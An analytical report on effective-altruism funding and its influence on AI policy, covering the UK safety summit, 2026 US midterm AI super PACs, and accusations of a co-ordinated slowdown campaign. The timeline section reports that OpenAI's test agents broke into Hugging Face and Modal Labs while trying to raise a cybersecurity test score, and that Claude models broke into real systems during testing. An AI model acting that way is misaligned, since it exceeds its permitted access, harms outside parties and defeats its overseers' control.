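The British government changed course faster than the American one. Its March 2023 white paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had raised the subject in speeches, set up a £100 million taskforce and announced an international AI Safety Summit. The summit would deal only with "frontier" AI, the most capable models.

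People with EA ties were close to all of this. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to "God-like AI", and EA groups welcomed his appointment. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September, including the Center for AI Safety, had received money from EA donors. One of the taskforce's first two researchers, David Krueger of Cambridge University, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent".

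Jess Whittlestone was informally advising several policy teams at the science department and arranging to work there one day a week. Her employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, urged people at an EA conference in June to take jobs or secondments in government. A government spokesperson said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement" and disputed that EA had influenced AI policy.

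The easiest influence to trace is that of a single paper. In July, Whittlestone's centre and another funded group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, helped write a proposal for regulating frontier models. Whittlestone's centre presented it in Downing Street to the prime minister's advisers on AI, and in September the government made frontier AI the summit's only subject. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced that decision. But staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft also helped write it, and Sunak was in close contact with the heads of the AI companies, who wanted to talk about the same models. He could have arrived at this agenda through the companies alone.

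The turn had larger causes. ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to AI, and after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, Sunak said he was looking "very carefully" at extinction risk. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with EA, said groups like his had petitioned ministers for years with less success. He wasn't sure they had "gotten any better at it" and thought instead that "the world's gotten worse."

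Access to government doesn't seem to be enough to change policy, since it didn't do so before 2023. The money probably mattered more once Sunak had decided to act, because it had already paid for researchers he could hire and papers his advisers could read. The taskforce he set up became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities but can't stop companies from releasing them. A taskforce drawn from trade unions and consumer groups would probably have started with jobs or discrimination.

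### Two networks in the midterms

Spending on American AI politics rose sharply in 2025. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), citing a Politico investigation, reports that allies of the industry tried to add a clause to that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In August 2025 the industry launched a super PAC network, Leading the Future, to seek a single federal law that would override the states' rules. Its opponents founded Public First in response.

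| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Spent on the midterms, from post-election reports | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
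| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million | At least $25.9 million |
| Biggest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |

The fundraising claims come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The spending totals and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which came out before two of Leading the Future's races had results.

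Independent expenditures are what a group spends on adverts and other campaigning without co-ordinating with a candidate. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the total for one network. The total for the other is the Democratic committee's spending, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), plus the Republican committee's $7.4 million, from Citation Needed's *Public First*. The Republican figure dates from before the election, so the true total may be higher.

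Both networks' wider totals are well above the independent expenditures they reported. Federal filings leave out spending on state contests, such as the governor's race in Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Independent expenditures also exclude gifts to other committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Non-profits can also run adverts that praise or attack a candidate. As NOTUS explains, if they avoid phrases such as "vote for", they only have to report a yearly total to the tax authorities.

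The table leaves out lobbying. Companies and non-profits disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but a company like Google or Meta reports one total for all the subjects it lobbies on, so the filings don't show how much it spent on AI.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives different totals of $44.4 million for the side that wants regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. These are also independent expenditures, but from an earlier count on 6 November. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the industry's political power and draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers. Treating the whole sum as EA money would therefore include many people who have no link to EA.

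### Who is behind Public First?

Public First Action, the parent organisation, is a 501(c)(4) and doesn't have to name its donors. It sends money to three super PACs, which must name theirs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is called Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run the network.

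Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on the condition that none of it would go to influencing federal elections. By April 2026, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that month that this money must have come from other donors, whom voters couldn't identify. The criticism has some credibility because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so Transformer might be expected to sympathise with Public First Action. Leading the Future's super PACs name all their donors, though its non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't.

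By the end of September, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to the Public First super PAC, together about three times the April figure for the whole network. Anthropic's total had risen to $40 million, and its later money could explain part of the increase if it came without the earlier condition.

If the network really had raised $80 million by June, at least $40 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Individuals named in the filings had given the network's super PACs only a little over $4 million by the end of September. This suggests that roughly $35 million came from people or organisations the public can't identify, although much of it may have paid for work other than elections.

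Anthropic's $40 million is a company's money, though critics often treat all this money as effective altruism's. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion article for Blaze Media, moves from Anthropic's lobbying on chip exports to Dustin Moskovitz's support for journalism as if they were parts of one campaign. The two efforts share people and beliefs, but Anthropic's rivals can fairly ask whether the rules it supports would help its business. That suspicion applies less to Coefficient Giving, which doesn't sell AI models.

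The individual donors are harder to classify. Transformer's tracker lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $2.15 million from five Anthropic employees, together about 80% of what named individuals gave to the Public First super PAC. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 because he was worried about the industry's political spending. In April, Transformer described the named donors as linked to EA and the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. Some probably count as EA-linked, but Amodei rejects the label, and Anthropic employees may have financial motives as well as their beliefs.

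None of the field's main donors, such as Moskovitz, Cari Tuna or Tallinn, is among the top donors in these records. Public First is therefore best described as a network that relies heavily on Anthropic, with some supporters from the EA community and many undisclosed donors.

### What the election money achieved

The most expensive AI contest was June's Democratic primary in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to stop Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to help him, by ynet's account, but he lost. Leading the Future's money helped to elect another supporter of regulation, Micah Lasher. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both sides' companies and promised to regulate them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

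The industry's victory also hurt its own fundraising. After protests from OpenAI employees, Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no new donations in the following quarter. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June.

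Both networks then mostly stayed out of the general election. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

Win rates are a poor measure of the spending's effect, because many of the candidates it supported were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, then advertised a success rate of about 92%. Most of Leading the Future's 41 winners also had safe seats. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts, including the South Carolina Senate seat, where it spent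 about $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham.

Public First's results mostly followed party lines. The Democrats it backed in the main contests won, among them Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, which is enough to explain the pattern without any AI money. The best example of Public First's money making a difference may be Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She narrowly won her primary after the network spent $1.6 million on her, which could have decided the result. But her opponent, a progressive, might well have supported AI rules too.

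Data centres influenced voters more obviously than either network did. Local voters opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. No Democratic election advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did this cycle, and candidates and groups ran another 387 that attacked big technology companies. These adverts cost more than $103 million, several times what Public First reported in independent expenditures. The economy was still the top issue in exit polls, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

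A donation also doesn't guarantee a vote. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than they fear the industry's money. If he's right, the election has changed AI politics mainly because of opinions the public already held.

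### The approach to conservatives

Republicans controlled the White House and Congress until the midterms, so funded groups needed conservative allies. Their most disputed attempt to find some is Humans First, which grew out of a Center for AI Safety project. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites a start-up loan from the center and incorporation records that listed the center's staff as the group's first employees.

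Humans First began as a bipartisan movement. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, an associate of Steve Bannon shared the event with an organiser from the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now for conservatives only and chaired by Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021. Its progressive staff would leave to form a separate organisation.

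The Dossier took the split as proof that the group was "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a popular movement. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that the two organisations had separated before she arrived. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots that manipulate children.

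Records show that a funded group created Humans First, and its website should make that plain to the conservatives it recruits. The records don't show that Kremer's views are fake. The Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, both conservative groups, have also supported *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) under their own names, alongside the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. There is less sign of a mass movement, since Fox News reviewed footage of five Humans First protests in July and found that few people had come.

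On 18 May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter in which they asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The White House was already considering a review of new models, and the New York Times had reported those discussions about two weeks earlier, so the letter can't have started them.

### What the groups asked for and didn't get

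Licensing AI developers is the clearest failure. Researchers at EA-funded think tanks recommended it in 2023 and two senators proposed it, but no American developer needs a licence today. State lawmakers have been more willing to act, though California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which EA-backed groups supported, in 2024 and signed a milder bill a year later.

The Trump administration spent its first year undoing what safety advocates had gained under Biden. It revoked Biden's executive order on AI and removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills. Industry lobbyists had more success. The Brennan Center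 (2025), a law and policy institute, found that much of the administration's AI plan echoed their talking points and avoided the subject of AI safety.

The administration partly changed its mind in 2026 after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that officials saw it as a threat to national security. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* also attributes the change to the new models' capabilities. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models early, and some officials wanted first access to every new model, but without the power to block its release. Funded groups had asked for government testing for years, but this White House became interested only after a company built a dangerous product.

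Events also made members of Congress more willing to listen. Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one, according to an article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Mowshowitz also reports that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, was convinced of the danger by the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A book that persuades a senior lawmaker may have more influence than a large advertising budget, but Casar was free to reject its argument.

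Trump's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks and asked Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. A month earlier, Michael had called AI warnings a campaign to scare people. Neither the report nor the reporting system requires companies to make their models safer.

Public First Action is still asking for a federal law that leaves states free to go further. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) describes a memo in which the group lists this among its aims for 2027 and plans to make AI a leading issue in the 2028 elections. Such a law does not yet have enough votes to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and Democrats have won at least 54 seats, so they would need up to six Republicans. They would also need the signature of a president who opposes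 binding rules. Most of the non-incumbent Republicans whom Public First backed for Congress lost.

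## Was the 2026 call for a slowdown organised by funded groups?

Funded groups partly organised the call. Encode AI, an advocacy group with EA-linked money, helped organise the summer's main open letter. Its general counsel was also among the first people to spread news of the resignation that put AI risk on front pages. But the alarm began with a real break-in by OpenAI's agents, and nobody has published a document showing that donors or their grantees planned what followed.

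In October 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the fullest case that the call for a slowdown was planned. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The summer's events are a good test of that charge because most have exact dates, a few of them to the minute.

### The summer in order

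- 11–13 July: AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public. Its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
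- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.
- 26 August: METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that test and study AI systems, published an independent investigation of the break-in. OpenAI published its own report the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.
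- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and his first post on X followed at 8:04 pm.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the government and the companies to co-ordinate on limiting the speed of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him.

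The Stanford Review presents this sequence as the work of one network. The table grades its main claims.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the letter | Documented | The letter acknowledges both |
| The signatories called for a slowdown | Mistaken | They asked for tools that would make one possible |
| Guidelight's leaders tie the letter to EA | Inferred | The evidence is past jobs, a forum account and a political donation |
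| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mistaken about the institute | He is one of several co-founders, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run it |
| Beth Barnes founded METR, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood | Documented | Shlegeris had co-founders |
| Over 1,200 agents colluded in the break-in | Partly mistaken | About 700 joined the attack |
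| METR and Redwood's report laid the groundwork for a campaign | Inferred | The evidence is the authors' social and work ties |
| The Wall Street Journal published 18 minutes before Coxon | Documented | Other accounts give matching times |
| Advocates reposted Coxon within 15 minutes | Documented | Their posts were public |
| The EA network planned Coxon's media run | Inferred | The speed shows preparation but not who directed it |
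| The companies' willingness to slow down was sudden | Mistaken | Altman had raised the idea in July |

### Who was behind the letter?

Notebookcheck also names Guidelight and Encode as the letter's organisers. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter post by amuse that supports the accusation of co-ordination, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. EA-linked money therefore helped to sustain an organisation that worked on the letter, but nobody has shown that a donor suggested the letter or paid for it specifically.

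The Stanford Review cites the backgrounds of Guidelight's two leaders but no grant to Guidelight itself. Page Hedley has had an account on EA's online forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy. Steven Adler worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom the Review calls an effective altruist, though Crawford is best known for promoting faster technological progress. The Review leaves out that Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for how they could reach so many people inside the AI companies.

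It also misdescribes the request. In the letter's core sentence, quoted by Willison, the signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Wildeford is an advocate himself, but OpenAI's endorsement supports his reading. The company says the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to the text reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

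Two days after launch, the letter had 1,293 signatories. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta's chief scientist. A small non-profit can send such people a draft but has little power to make them sign.

The letter gathered more than 1,100 signatures within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, so the organisers probably either moved very fast or had started earlier. If they started before the break-in, they planned the letter in advance, but it can't have begun as a scheme to exploit the break-in, because nobody knew that was coming.

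### The investigation of the break-in

Much of The Stanford Review's case against METR and Redwood concerns who joined which EA group, who shared a house and who dated or married whom. A more relevant detail is that Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the investigation, used to work at Coefficient Giving, which gave Redwood more than $70 million in 2026. METR has also announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

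Readers should know about these ties, but METR and Redwood were investigating a break-in that OpenAI had already admitted, and The Stanford Review does not dispute any of their findings.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is the critics' best evidence of organised publicity. He was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and posted from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal had an interview ready, so someone must have arranged it beforehand.

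The first three people to repost him were Wildeford, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $2 million for the group in 2025. These three professional advocates are unlikely to have found an empty account by chance within 15 minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) identifies the 14th person to repost him as Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient.

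Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He also told the Washington Post that he had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he said he asked them after he posted. That request alone doesn't explain such fast reposts, but the people he had asked for advice may already have known his plans.

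Pirate Wires published the most damaging report on 24 September. It had obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Two unnamed people said the firm was working with him. Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not at all". If the firm was already working with him, his answer was misleading. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that neither he nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires.

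The email shows help with publicity the day after the post, not before it. Pirate Wires also reported that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to overlap with Coxon's announcement, which would mean the firm knew the date beforehand. But the outlet's own summary, copied in SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), attributes the claim about the interviews to one source.

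DEY. works for Eliezer Yudkowsky and for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads. Its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, one of the sharpest critics of effective altruism, so sharing a publicist is poor evidence of sharing a message. It would matter much more if a funded group had paid for the firm's work on Coxon, but no published evidence shows who paid, if anyone did.

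### Was he a plant?

Some critics go further and say EA prepared Coxon years ago. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon received $20,159 from Good Ventures' scholarship programme in 2022. Goertzel takes the sum from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, and admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". The programme did exist, and Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* gives its total as about $4.8 million over two years but doesn't name the recipients.

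Goertzel thinks Coxon followed the advice of 80,000 Hours, which has encouraged people to join AI companies and change them from within. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalist community.

But Coxon's career fits the theory badly. He specialised in pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety. A friend tried to persuade him to stop because pretraining could be dangerous, but he carried on. He moved to safety research only a week before he quit, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

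Money doesn't explain his decision either. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest in how people see the industry. A scholarship might have helped form his views, but that is different from a donor directing his resignation four years later.

Joe Benton, a colleague of Coxon's who had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic in late August to join METR. He later wrote that "we may not survive" the race to build superhuman machines. Benton had a much closer tie to a funded group than Coxon did and gave a similar warning, but his departure didn't start a global argument.

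### The bills in Congress

The Stanford Review also looks for influence behind two bills that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It reports that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. US companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings normally combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. Anthropic is also an AI company with commercial interests, not an EA-linked fund.

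Lieu cited the break-in as the reason for his bill. Obernolte was already working on AI legislation. He and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill in early June, the same week OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). According to the Review itself, his July bill was an amended version of an earlier one.

The Stanford Review doesn't mention a clearer case, the laws against building superintelligence that politicians in Britain and the United States proposed in September. TIME reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one" (quoted in Ji, 2026, *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*). Ji first claimed that the group had drafted both bills, but later corrected this. He names Tallinn as ControlAI's only publicly known funder.

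ControlAI's role is direct evidence that a funded group shaped legislation. According to Ji's dates, Senator Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so ControlAI's work on it can't have been a response to his resignation. Sanders then used Coxon's warning to call senators to a private briefing. But ControlAI wanted a ban, while the employees' letter asked only for a way to slow down if necessary. Groups following one plan would probably have made the same demand.

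### The other explanation

The summer's events make sense without a hidden organiser. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked other companies. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. By the end of July he had also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He was therefore moving towards Amodei's position six weeks before the essay came out.

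In the week Coxon left, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during testing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after the thread began and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a co-ordinated slowdown. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

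Altman has no clear tie to effective altruism, although OpenAI once took a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Musk is a weaker example of an outsider because he funded early research at the Future of Life Institute. Both may have had business reasons to support limits that would also bind their rivals, but then the call for a slowdown would be a campaign by companies rather than donors. The industry was also divided, with Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang arguing against a broad slowdown.

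Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission. If he is right, the companies were probably not using their staff to spread fear of extinction.

The break-in can't fully explain the jump in public attention, which came in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Coxon and the publicity around him clearly mattered too. But the advocacy network already existed in 2024, when Jan Leike's warning on leaving OpenAI drew a small fraction of this attention. Advocates helped the 2026 call start quickly, but something else had changed since 2024, and a summer of AI break-ins is an obvious candidate.

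### Preparing publicity and manufacturing concern

Almost every campaign prepares its publicity by choosing a date, briefing a reporter and asking friends to share the announcement. Companies do this when they launch a phone, and charities do it when they publish a report on malaria. This preparation affects how many people hear a message and how soon.

Manufacturing concern means causing people to express a fear they would not otherwise have, or making a paid message look independent. Coxon's case has some features of the second. If DEY. was working for him, viewers who heard "Not at all" got a false picture of how he had reached them. But nobody has shown that he didn't believe what he said. Even amuse concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post". There is good evidence for the narrower claim, made by both amuse and David Sacks, that an existing advocacy network carried the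 message to the public.

Donors might still have influenced the summer's events gradually, through the courses, fellowships and scholarships they have funded over the past decade. Some of the people trained this way now work at AI companies. If many of the letter's signatories came through those programmes, EA money played some part in it. That wouldn't make the letter a conspiracy, and the signatories could still be right about the danger.

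The Stanford Review's article includes no response from the people it accuses. EA leaders have replied to the wider criticism of the movement, but not to the specific charge of co-ordination. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in a report published by the Khaleej Times, that people sometimes "genuinely misinterpret" the movement's ideas. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said in the same report that EA is now large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world".

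### Records that would decide it

Five kinds of record could settle most of the dispute:

- Grant agreements for Encode and Guidelight would show whether a donor paid for the letter or made money depend on its wording.
- Dated drafts and invitations to sign would show whether the organisers started before the break-in and who first proposed the letter.
- DEY.'s contract and invoices would show when it began helping Coxon and who paid.
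- Messages among Coxon, the advocates who reposted him and Coefficient's staff before 8 September would show whether they were giving a friend advice or following a donor's instructions.
- A comparison of the signatories with lists of people who received EA-linked scholarships, fellowships or training would show how much of the letter's support came from people whose careers donors had helped.

The messages are the most important evidence for judging the charge of a secret campaign. If they show that donors chose the date and the words, The Stanford Review was right about its central claim despite its errors. They may instead show a worried researcher asking people he trusted how to get noticed, in which case the summer's campaign was an ordinary one with unusually good timing.

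## Does dependence on a few donors bias the field?

Dependence on a few donors probably does bias the field, but in more than one direction. Coefficient Giving, which provided about 70% of EA-linked money for AI safety in 2025, seems to have favoured people who work with AI companies over people who want to stop those companies. On the other hand, some specialists may be too quick to see danger in their own experiments. Nobody has measured how the field's conclusions would differ if other donors had paid for the research.

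### How a donor can shape a field without giving orders

Funders shape research mostly by choosing who does it. In older sciences, they can judge applicants by their degrees, publications and past results. AI safety had no specialised courses or university programmes when the money arrived, as Campos and Schiff point out, so funders had to rely on their own judgement. They were probably most impressed by people who already reasoned like them.

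A funder who chooses badly may not find out for years, because nobody can directly measure whether a grant has reduced the risk of extinction. Grantmakers look for indirect signs of progress instead, and which signs they choose depends on what they already believe about AI.

The field's dominant beliefs changed around the time Open Philanthropy arrived. Early work centred on Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff thought that controlling a superhuman AI would be extremely hard and that one might appear suddenly. From 2015, influence moved to people such as Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who expected more gradual progress and were more hopeful about solving the technical problems. Under Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy became the main funder. It directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, of which MIRI received $14 million,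 according to Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott's *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025).

This history counts against David Sacks's account, because a funder that wanted to frighten the public would have given much more to the people with the most frightening message.

People who need their grants renewed may also censor themselves. Around 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that Open Philanthropy would never tell anyone what to say, but that people who might embarrass it or Dustin Moskovitz would get less and less money until they took the hint. Habryka said his own organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, so he isn't a neutral witness.

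Another critic, who was more comfortable with political caution, described pressure to check with others before speaking. The critic suspected that the Center for AI Safety would never have published its extinction statement if its director had been closer to Open Philanthropy. But according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the center's funds. If both are right, a group can depend heavily on a funder and still do something the funder's circle would have discouraged.

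Sceptics of AI risk may keep quiet too. One wrote that people in EA who privately think the fear is nonsense will politely say the danger is hard to predict. Another said nobody had censored his views, though people had largely ignored his arguments. A confidential survey of grantees and rejected applicants would be much better evidence than these few accounts.

A large funder can also end a line of work by leaving it. Open Philanthropy announced around 2024 that it was leaving some causes. Habryka says that in practice it stopped funding organisations associated with certain ideas, even for their work on other subjects. His example was research on whether AI systems could be sentient. That subject still has money because other donors, including Macroscopic, fund work on AI welfare.

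Attempts to avoid conflicts of interest can make the concentration of funding worse. Habryka says that the Alignment Research Center and METR, which grew out of it, tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money and took a very large share of what other donors gave. That left less for groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down.

### What scholars have found

Gebru (2022) claimed in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that EA was driving the AI research agenda. Later academic work supports part of this claim, mainly by describing how the EA community recruits people and produces ideas.

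In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the AI safety field's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might join a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, choose a career in AI because of forum discussions, and then get her safety research from the same forum. They call the result an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or ordinary computer science.

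In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered prizes for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and received 135 entries. It also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a forecasting tournament, because it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear objections, although it still chose the questions and the winners.

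For *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) observed EA's online communities for four years without taking part, analysed 4,836 public texts and traced money between organisations. Like Weiss-Blatt, she argues that EA used the cause of fighting poverty to attract newcomers while its core members were committed to AI risk. She also writes, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that the core members' donations go to effective altruists themselves, including students at elite universities. If donors, advisers and recipients all belong to one community, fewer of them have a reason to challenge its assumptions.

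Gleiberman avoided interviews because she expected guarded answers. She prioritized posts by leaders and core members. This is a sensible way to study what they believe, but it could understate dissent.

Taillandier and colleagues found more disagreement in their work on AI, which draws on 46 interviews with people in EA, existential-risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, plus 15 more on AI safety. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that EA's leaders had moved towards existential risk and might seem out of touch with other members. Taillandier and colleagues still conclude that EA funders try to remake academic fields from within.

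A computer science professor said he thought he would lose his funding, and be unable to support his students, if he spent more time on AI safety. Academic funding was therefore also biased, against AI safety, and EA's money may have corrected that bias while creating another.

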